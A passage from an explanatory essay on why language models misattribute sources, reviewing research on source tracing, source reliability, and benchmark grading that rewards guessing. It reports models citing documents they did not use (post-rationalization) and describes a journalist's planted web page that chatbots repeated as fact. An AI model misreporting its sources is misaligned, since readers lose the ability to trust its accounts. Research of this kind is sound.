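| Varied restatements, with practice in citing | 95.2% | 54.2% |

More repetition taught the model to recognize the document but made the model slightly worse at citing it. Training on paraphrases without practice in using the titles also worked less well than the full method.

Huang and colleagues checked whether the model was guessing titles from the subject of the question. They ranked all 6,822 titles by their similarity to each question and answer, and the right title came 208th on average. Even on the questions where the title gave the least help, about 40% of the citations were correct, so the model had learned actual links between facts and documents.

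Without any special training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers on scientific papers and 0.0 for its citations. The comparison with the Qwen models is a little unfair, because the software could limit them to titles that existed but could not do this for GPT-4.1. The scoring also accepted only one paper per question, even if another would have supported the answer. Still, GPT-4.1 was clearly far better at answering questions about the content than at identifying which paper it was in. Its citations were better on Wikipedia, at 23.0%, probably because the title of a Wikipedia article is usually the name of its subject.

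Limiting a model to existing titles prevents invented sources. Even so, about two thirds of the trained model's citations on scientific papers named a real document other than the expected paper. Some of these documents may have supported the answer anyway, but the rest of the citations are false attributions.

These experiments show that models can learn where information came from, so they lose track of sources because of how developers train them. But changing this would require much more training data. Huang and colleagues added 2.75 billion tokens to a collection of 390 million, about seven times as many as it originally held. At that ratio, FineWeb, a public collection of web text with up to 15 trillion tokens, would need more than 100 trillion extra. As a less demanding option, Khalifa and colleagues suggest training models to cite only selected sources that developers consider reliable.

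### Finding the document from outside

Even when a model can't name its source, someone else might be able to find it. In 2023, Teresa Kubacka thought nobody could trace what ChatGPT had learned to a particular training example. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested how close outside methods can now come to finding a model's source.

Li and colleagues created FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist, and continued pretraining nine models on it. Because the facts were invented, they knew which article each one came from. They asked the models short questions about the articles, then used several tracing methods to rank the documents most likely to support each answer.

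Tracing an answer to its source article is easy if the two share an unusual name, so Li and colleagues made the test harder. They added paraphrased articles, which counted as correct sources, and "anti-documents", which kept an article's topic, name and style but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the question. A method that only matches similar text will pick the anti-document. They also disguised many questions, for example by surrounding them with irrelevant text.

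The best ordinary search method averaged 37.3 on Recall@10, the percentage of answers for which a correct source appeared among the ten highest-ranked documents. A method trained to tell supporting documents from merely similar ones reached 52.2. Another method, which needed no such training, combined text similarity with the model's internal activity and scored 42.3. This was better than text similarity alone, so the models' internal states probably contain some information about the source that the wording of their answers does not.

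Even with ten guesses and a collection known to contain the source, the best method missed it about half the time. Four of the five types of question were disguised, which lowers the average, but a real training set is many millions of times larger and may contain the same claim in hundreds of places. Finding a document that supports an answer also doesn't prove that the model learned the answer there. Other methods estimate how much each training example influenced an output, but Silvello describes them as computationally demanding and approximate, and thinks that tracing is realistic only for open models with documented training data. ChatGPT was not such a model, so Davis had no way to find out which texts it had drawn on for the AAAS study.

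### How people remember a source

People also lose track of where they learned things. In 1993 the psychologists Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay proposed the source monitoring framework to explain how people judge the origin of a memory. According to *Monitoring what is real*, which summarises the framework, people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, because memories do not come with labels that specify it. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that she heard it on the radio. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* lists other clues, including the time and place, the feelings the person had, and the mental effort involved.

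When these clues are missing, people often choose a plausible source. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of people who decide they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. People also guess by frequency. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* describes experiments in which participants who could not remember a source guessed in proportion to how often each source had appeared with that type of item. The model in the calculation above does much the same when it names J 40% of the time.

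Remembering content is also easier than remembering its source. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) explain in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* that people can recognize something from fairly vague information but need more complete information to say where it came from. GPT-4.1 seems to show a similar pattern when its answers are good but its citations are missing.

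A model has fewer kinds of clues to a source than a person does. A person reads an article at a particular time and place, perhaps on a train, and remembering some of that may later help her identify it. Pretraining gives a model only the text, so its clues are things like vocabulary and style. These might suggest that a claim came from a medical journal rather than a tabloid, but they will rarely identify the article.

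*Memory Traces* (2024) makes a similar comparison and concludes that language models preserve little information about the origin of what they remember, "in stark contrast to human memory". This probably overstates how well people remember sources, given how often they guess. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) borrows the term "source amnesia" from psychology. Its example is Meta's LLaMA-2, which named a fake article when asked to cite a source for its answer, then summarized the article. "Amnesia" describes the result well enough, but it suggests that the model once knew the source, which is wrong if the training text never connected the claim with its source.

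### Telling the prompt from memory

Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for distinguishing what one perceived from what one imagined. The closest equivalent for a model is distinguishing text it was given from text it produced. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with single words. Most models did well as long as they had reproduced the given word correctly. The largest one reported, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, was right 94.4% of the time in separate exchanges and 100% when the trials formed one continuing conversation. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model with 12 billion weights, fell to 47.9% in the continuing conversation. The words were still in the models' input, so the test did not measure memory of pretraining, but it does show that larger models can keep track of where text in their input came from.

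A related question is whether an answer came from the prompt or from the weights. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, looked for a sign of the answer's source in the internal activity of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They took passages from Wikipedia and checked whether each model could produce certain names in them from its weights alone. They removed the names it could produce, so that those answers had to come from the weights, and left in the names it couldn't, so that those answers had to come from the passage.

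They then trained probes to tell the two situations apart. The best probes scored about 0.95 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text, without the model's internal activity, scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so the text contained some information about the difference, but far too little to explain the probes' scores. A simple version of the probe was also at least 94% accurate on two other sets of questions without retraining.

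A probe might only have learned to detect whether the answer appeared in the prompt. To check this, Boer and colleagues put the correct answer into an unrelated passage. The simple probe's score dropped to 0.724, and a more complex probe's score fell almost to chance. So the signal is real, but the probes rely partly on shortcuts. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) tested a similar detector. On a collection of book passages it scored between 0.84 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, but on another collection it did no better than chance.

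At best, these probes show that a model's internal state differs when it uses its weights instead of its input. They can't identify which document an answer came from. The difference matters when a chatbot claims to be quoting an article the user has supplied, because its internal state may reflect that the words came from elsewhere. It doesn't help much when a chatbot answers from memory and has to choose between two journals, since either answer would come from the weights.

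### When the source is in view

With retrieval, the documents are part of the model's input when it answers. If it cites a page for something the page doesn't contain, the loss of source information during training can't explain the false citation. The model may have misread the page, confused two pages, or answered from memory and cited a page afterwards.

In the tests by Boer and colleagues, when either the prompt or memory would have been enough, the probe indicated that the models used the prompt 87.1% of the time. But models sometimes prefer what they have memorized when it conflicts with the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models and found that larger models tend to favour the memorized answer, and that models in general tend to do so when the question is about something that appears often in training data. The size of the effect varied a lot between model families.

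Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and a retrieved page says it is Berlin. The model might take the answer from that page, or it might already know the answer and cite the page because it matches. The output would be the same in both cases, but in the second the citation would be correct without being faithful.

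Some systems work this way by design, because they write the answer first and then search for documents to support it. Wallat and colleagues chose Cohere's Command R+, which had a better chance of being faithful because it has the documents from the start and was built for this kind of task. They gave it questions that people had asked online, with five Wikipedia passages for each.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+ would cite a passage that had nothing to do with its answer. They took a short phrase from one of the model's cited answers and added it to another passage. For example, when asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, Command R+ correctly answered Carl Weathers. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked again. Command R+ gave the same answer, but now also cited the Nixon passage.

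When the original phrase appeared again in the new answer, the model cited a random document to which the researchers had added the phrase 12% of the time. The rate was 57% when they added it to a document that the model had judged relevant but never cited, and 55% when they added it to one that the model had cited for something else. They concluded that the model often settles on an answer and then looks for pages containing the same words, which they call post-rationalization.

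The experiment shows clearly that Command R+ matches words when it chooses citations. It is weaker evidence that the answers came from memory, because the model could have found the answer in a genuine source and then added the altered page because it contained the same phrase. Wallat and colleagues also gave the model the altered documents alone, and it recovered the original phrase 14% to 21% of the time, so the added words may sometimes have acted as a hint. The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is the share of planted phrases that led to a citation in the worst of three conditions, not the share of the model's normal citations that are unfaithful. The test covered only one model and one set of questions.

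Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model that answers from its weights should either leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. The probes by Boer and colleagues suggest that software might detect some of these cases. Naming "model memory" would be more honest than citing a page the model didn't use, although readers would still have to check whether the claim was true.

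## Whether a model can tell reliable text from unreliable text

A model that could name all its sources would still need to know which of them to trust. Lou Mendola, commenting on Davis's article, thought ChatGPT lacked this judgement. Language models can, to some extent, learn less from unreliable text during training, rate a source sensibly when someone asks, and favour the better source when documents in their input disagree. They often don't do these things very well, but a stronger version of Mendola's view, that language models cannot separate good text from bad at all, would be an overstatement.

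### Learning less from unreliable text

Pretraining penalizes bad predictions in the same way whether the text is true or false, so it doesn't directly reward a model for treating a conspiracy website as unreliable. It might do so indirectly, because reliable documents help to predict other documents. Other pages will probably match an encyclopedia on where a queen was born, but they are less likely to match an anonymous forum post.

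Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn to tell reliable text from unreliable text. They further trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on questions and answers about famous people, with a random alias in place of each person's name. Other training documents contained definitions that linked an alias to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition carried one of two tags, which were also random strings.

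In the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers. The data might define xyz as Cleopatra and elsewhere say that xyz was a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never agreed, so the data might define abc as Socrates but say that abc lived in the United Kingdom. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one, all for new aliases and new people. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked questions about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had the reliable tag.

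Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because ordinary training produced it.

They describe the effect as small but significant. It first became noticeable in a version of Pythia with 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger versions, perhaps partly because the task depends on facts smaller models don't know, such as where Socrates lived. The effect also appeared in other families of language model and in a small image-recognition network. But the model didn't completely ignore unreliable text. In the first stage, false definitions still made its answers slightly worse than no definitions did.

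A tag's good record could also mislead the model. When the reliable tag was right for 95% of people instead of all of them, the model absorbed the false definitions with that tag more than the true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers contradicted the false ones.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave some of the new definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this tag than with the reliable one. If it had simply learned to trust the reliable tag, it should have done better with that one. They don't know why it didn't, although the reliable tag did better than the new one when they combined the two stages into one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can learn to discount a source with a bad record than that they learn to trust one with a good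 record.

The mechanism is also uncertain. After the first stage, training on a definition with the reliable tag changed the model's weights in a direction closer to that of training on the matching questions and answers, so learning the definition also improved the answers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers a source's reliability to explain its training data. If so, it probably doesn't use that inference when it answers, since a probe of its internal activity during a question could not recover which tag the definition had carried. A model might therefore hold a claim more firmly because of its source, even after it no longer retains information about that source.

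### Useless text and source labels

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied the related question of how junk text affects what a model learns from useful text. They trained models on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of this information the models stored. When each fact appeared 100 times and there was no other text, the models stored about 1 bit per weight. When they added seven times as much junk text, the models stored as little as a twentieth as much information from the biographies, even though each fact still appeared 100 times.

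A special marker at the start of every useful biography prevented most of this loss. For a model with 100 million weights, the figures mean a drop from about 100 million bits to 5 million without the marker, or to 50 million with it. Showing the useful facts more often also helped:

| Training text | Times each useful fact appeared | Reduction in useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| 7/8 junk | 100 | Up to 20-fold |
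| 7/8 junk | 300 | 3-fold |
| 7/8 junk | 600 | 1.5-fold |
| 7/8 junk | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| 7/8 junk, useful text marked | 100 | 2-fold |
| 7/8 junk, useful text marked | 300 | None |

All of these compare with 100 appearances and no junk.

The junk text in this experiment consisted of biographies of people drawn from another 100 million invented ones, so most of these people never came up twice. Their biographies were no less true than the useful ones, but they were useless for predicting later text. When Allen-Zhu and Li used only 1,000 people for the junk, so that the same facts kept coming back, it did no harm. The marker therefore taught the models which text was worth memorizing because it would recur, a standard that a popular rumour would also meet.

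Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that real domain names, such as wikipedia.org, would work like their marker. Their abstract presents this as a finding, but the experiment used an artificial marker. Later studies tried real labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put the domain name before each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match a normal model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference in that study, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that they can help if they are detailed enough. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can also make a model worse at working out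 what kind of text it is reading when it has seen only a little of the text.

These gains are in learning speed and general performance, and they don't show whether a model trained with labels believes fewer falsehoods. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing that. They trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on 40,000 artificial documents built around a false claim, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They found that it didn't matter how credible the documents' sources appeared. This is a reason not to expect much from the effect Krasheninnikov and colleagues found, although the experiments differ. Krasheninnikov's random tags had built up a track record during training, and 40,000 documents that all agree may outweigh any doubts about their sources.

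In 2026, gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, fine-tuned a model on false documents with different introductions. Stating that a document was false had little effect on how much the model came to believe its claims, but crediting it to a known fiction author or having a credible expert deny it reduced that belief significantly. The experiments were informal, but they suggest that models learn more readily from familiar signs of unreliability than from a bare warning.

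### Rating a source, and using the rating

Models can also judge sources when asked. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on 132 real news sites that differed in reliability and popularity. The models' ratings of the sites had a correlation of 0.41 with a composite of established reliability ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is moderate agreement, and far more than models that knew nothing about the sites would show.

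Researchers also tested whether models use what they know about a source's reliability. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. Then they told it that a certain news site gave a particular figure, usually a wrong one, and asked again. A sensible model should move its answer further towards the figure when the site is reliable. The correlation between the site's reliability and the size of the change was 0.02 to 0.06.

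That correlation combines questions whose answers differ greatly in size, which could hide a real effect. But Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared cases that shared both the question and the distortion of the true answer. Models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time, barely above chance. They responded about twice as strongly to a site's popularity as to its reliability, although both effects were weak. The findings were similar in the two models that the researchers tested with the figure presented as a web search result.

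When the prompt told models to rate the site first, the size of their changes correlated with their own ratings at 0.46. So models can apply a judgement about reliability if they have just made one, but they rarely do so without being asked. Newer and larger models were generally better at keeping a correct answer under pressure (GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo), but they were no better at favouring reliable sites. GPT-5 was among the newest models in the test, so more recent ones may do better.

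Perhaps models respond better when the prompt simply gives a source's accuracy. Suppose a question has four options, and a predictor that is right with probability p picks option D. When it is wrong, it picks one of the other three at random. Bayes' rule gives the factor by which its answer should multiply the odds of D:

- p ÷ ((1 − p) / 3) = 3p / (1 − p)

On a question with four options, a predictor that is right 90% of the time should multiply the odds of the answer it gives by 27. One that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing and should leave the odds unchanged, while one that is never right should rule out its answer. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), which used predictors of this kind, two models moved towards the answer of a predictor that the prompt described as never right.

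Models also differ in how much a source's stated reliability affects them. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often a misleading source led four models to its wrong answer. As the reliability stated in the prompt rose from 20% to 90%, the rate rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for Google's Gemma and from 2.6% to 20.3% for Claude. GPT's rate stayed between 7% and 10%. That could be good judgement, since a model that is sure of its answer has reason to ignore even a source that is usually right. Qwen's rate is hard to defend because it stayed between 26% and 28% whatever the prompt said about reliability.

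### When two documents disagree

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on conflicting documents. They used invented people, places and organizations so that the models could not already know the answers. Each model saw two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to choose which was right. Schuster and colleagues first presented the tables without sources, then credited them to invented sources of different kinds. They measured how much the sources changed the probability of an answer:

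- Source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

If a model gave answer A a probability of 0.5 without sources, and 0.6 when a government agency supported A and a social media user supported a different answer, its preference for the agency would be 0.1. The researchers also swapped the order of the tables, because models tend to favour a particular position.

Each of the 13 models ranked the four kinds of source consistently, and the rankings were similar across models. Overall, government agencies came first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

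The comparisons here differed from those of Ashkinaze and colleagues, which could explain why the results look inconsistent. Telling a government agency from a random username is easier than telling a reliable news site from an unreliable one. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* also had not already given an answer, so they had little besides the source to base a choice on.

The preference for credible sources was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set one government agency against social media users in three ways:

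| Support for the social media version | What the models did | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | All sided with social media | 34 points |
| One user, whose table appears twice | All sided with social media | 30 points |
| Two users named above a single table | Kept their preference for the government | 6 points |

Two people making the same claim might be some evidence against what a government agency says, but one person repeating a claim is not. The models, however, responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Humans have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. People tend to find a statement more accurate after seeing it again, sometimes even when its source is not credible.

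Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking. Schuster and colleagues got better results by training a small Gemma model to give the same answer with or without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preferences.

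A model's stated preference between sources is also an imperfect guide to how it uses them. Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the one the models had acted on but stronger, and in 38 it was the opposite.

The test was somewhat artificial because the models had to pick an answer without reasoning first, and because the conflicting details were equally plausible, which they often are not in real documents. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question.

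### The hot-dog champion

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tried something similar on chatbots that the public uses. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, he says he published an article on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". The article ranked him first and described a South Dakota contest that he had made up. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, were repeating this as fact. He also invented traffic police who were famous for hula-hooping, and the interviewer found an AI Overview that described two of them by name.

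A developer could not train a new model on the article in a day, so the chatbots must have retrieved it. The test therefore does not show whether models learn less from unreliable text during training. It also differs from *Whose Facts Win?* because the chatbots had no other document to prefer. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the topic was a flat line, which made it easy for one page to dominate.

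The chatbots needed to detect that their only evidence was Germain's praise of himself on his personal website. They could then have attributed the claim to him, added a warning or declined to answer. *The SMeL Test* (2025) includes a similar task, in which a model gets a single untrustworthy document that answers a question, and the correct response is to abstain. Retrieval may make this harder. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that false claims were particularly influential when the prompt presented them as the official result of a lookup tool. Germain's article may therefore have carried more weight as a search result than the same claims would have if he had typed them into the chat.

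Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest in Paris that she won. A chatbot still named Germain as the champion. Germain thinks this happened mainly because his BBC article and some blog posts had repeated his claim by then, even though the BBC article said it was untrue. The repetition may have influenced the model, as it did in *Whose Facts Win?*, or it may have influenced only the search engine, so that the model never saw Notopoulos's article.

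Repeating Germain's title shows poor judgement of sources, but a chatbot that credits the claim to his website has still made a correct attribution.

### Repeating a falsehood in good faith

Models have some knowledge of which sources are reliable, so "simply unable" is too strong a description of these results. But they often fail to apply that knowledge, and repetition can easily outweigh it. They resemble a reader who could tell you that a website is dubious if you asked, but otherwise quotes it. She is careless, but she isn't lying if she believes what she quotes.

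A model can also come to believe a falsehood in the functional sense. After Slocum and colleagues trained their Llama model on the false baking temperature, it repeated the higher temperature and also used it in tasks such as writing software for an oven. With most of the false claims they tried, telling the model that its training had included something false made little difference, and the model usually defended the claim when another model argued against it for four turns. Probes of its internal activity also classified most of the false claims as true.

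The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text. It is therefore unclear what the model believed and whether its answers were honest mistakes.

A false claim in the prompt had a shallower effect. Models used it in their work but often abandoned it when challenged, which suggests that they had kept their earlier belief. However, Slocum and colleagues mostly chose claims that the model had reason to reject. ChatGPT probably had no earlier view about which technology journalist eats the most hot dogs. When it repeated Germain's title, it was probably not contradicting anything it believed, so by the traditional definition it was not lying. It also did not lie to Davis about the AAAS study if,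 as Marc Rossner suggested, it had absorbed somebody else's lie during training.

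## Why a model names a source instead of saying it does not know

A model that has lost track of a source could say so. ChatGPT could have told Davis that it had no study to back up its claim about tweets, but it named the AAAS. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers the best-known explanation for guesses like this. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), in April 2026. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it or had worked there before.

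"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, even though it was told to answer only if it knew. When asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, and none got the title or the year right. Like the false attributions in the AAAS study, these dissertation titles credit a real author with an invented work.

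### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues first argue that pretraining produces such errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. Suppose the text includes many statements about people's birthdays, and 20% of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. Alan Turing found that the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. So in more text of the same kind, about 20% of the birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the model had never seen.

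A model that has learned the text well will leave about that much probability for unseen birthdays. But it can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to false statements. This gives a rough lower limit:

- Hallucination rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once

Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved a narrower version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The newer work adds prompts and the option of saying "I don't know", and derives the limit from a more general result. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors, and the model's own probabilities sort them into valid and invalid. Then:

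- Error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible errors. V/E is tiny for birthdays because there are far more plausible wrong dates than right ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things happen. For example, if a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If the model sorted 25% of the statements wrongly and both V/E and δ were close to zero, at least about half of what it generated would be wrong.

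The limit applies to models fresh from pretraining, which rewards calibration. It doesn't show that every model must hallucinate. A program that looks up the answers to a fixed list of questions in a database, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never makes anything up, but it is very bad at predicting text.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this argument does not easily explain invented references. Authors want people to know about their work, so a publication usually appears many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Few publications should appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may simply be worse than a database at storing publication titles.

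Another possible reason is that links between a paper and a particular finding are much rarer than mentions of the paper. The argument therefore fits spliced attributions better if we count links instead of titles. The fit still isn't exact, because the proof assumes facts with no pattern, and medical findings tend to appear in medical journals.

*Innovation* (2026) points out another limitation of Kalai and Vempala's original framework, which has no notion of truth beyond what the documents could contain. Under it, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. This standard is strange for factual questions but fairly good for attributions, since even a true claim can be credited to the wrong source.

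### What a wrong answer costs

After pretraining, developers train models further and could teach them to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing scores higher on average even if p is 0.01.

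"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score it lower than an otherwise fair answer that contains factual errors.

They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
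| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 points |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 points |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini did better than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt included a statement that only correct answers would earn credit and an instruction to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose because some of the guesses it had previously withheld were right.

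Kalai and colleagues propose giving wrong answers a penalty and stating it in the question. To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then:

- p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives it as 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. The best choice depends heavily on the penalty:

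| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The same calculation applies to citations. A model that is 60% sure which journal published a study should name the journal in a pub quiz, where a wrong answer loses no points, but not in a medical report if a false reference would do three times as much harm as a correct one would do good.

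Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the scoring rules. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, so they can adjust how much they guess. But they didn't adjust enough, and at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

The researchers also tested a simple way of reducing errors: having the model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagree. On the ordinary questions, which don't mention scoring, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. When each wrong answer lost a point, it raised the model's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer who chooses between methods by accuracy would therefore reject one that prevents many false answers.

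### Objections to the grading explanation

These experiments show which behaviour the usual scoring rewards, but not that it made models guess. OpenAI's post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but do encourage guessing. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model identically except for how their wrong answers are graded.

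GPT-5-mini is also a partial counterexample. It left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered while most leaderboards still ranked models by accuracy, so developers can train a model to abstain without waiting for the leaderboards to change. Kalai and colleagues could reply that such a model ranks lower, which gives its developer a reason to train it to guess again.

A more serious problem with using grading to explain false citations is that users often don't ask for citations. ChatGPT could have answered Davis without mentioning the AAAS, and a test that checks only the answer gives no credit for adding a made-up study. Grading may still be responsible if the people or models that judge answers during training give higher scores to those that cite specific evidence. That seems plausible to me, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it.

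Stating a penalty for wrong answers also has limits outside a test. Kalai and colleagues note that users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Their scoring allows only correct, wrong and abstaining answers, but when a model only partly recalls a source, the most useful reply is often a hedged answer, such as "I think this was in *Science*, but check".

### Why a familiar name invites a guess

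In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, when it answers a question or declines to. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognizable concept, and traced how these features strengthen or suppress one another.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, because a user's question activates features that lead it to decline. If the question contains a name the model recognizes, other features suppress these, and the model answers. It therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model invented a sport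 for Batkin.

The same mechanism can produce a false attribution. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which is by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, the model declined. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to suppress the default of declining, even though the model couldn't recall what he had written. It then produced a well-known paper from the right field.

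Recognizing a name is much easier than recalling a specific fact about it, and a correct citation requires the specific fact. A model is most likely to recognize the names of well-known journals and newspapers, and it is also most likely to produce those names by chance, as in the earlier calculation with the famous journal J. If this explanation is right, false attributions should be most common for moderately famous people, because a model would decline to answer about someone whose name it did not recognize and would know the works of someone as famous as Darwin.

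The evidence comes from a small model and a few prompts, and the researchers say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The questions also contained the names, whereas ChatGPT supplied the AAAS's name itself. A familiar name may have the same effect once the model has written it, but that is a conjecture.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando et al. found a similar mechanism using a different method. They identified directions in a model's internal activity that indicate whether it can recall facts about a person, film, song or city. By changing the activity along these directions, they made the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it didn't. They found the directions in a model that had only been pretrained, but the same directions also controlled refusals in its chat version. So pretraining may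 already give a model a rough signal of what it knows, which later training can connect to declining to answer.

### How much current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how willing they are to guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced its test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. In October 2026 the company launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a 3,000-question version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Models answer its questions from memory, without tools.

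The test has three main measures:

- Accuracy = correct answers / all questions
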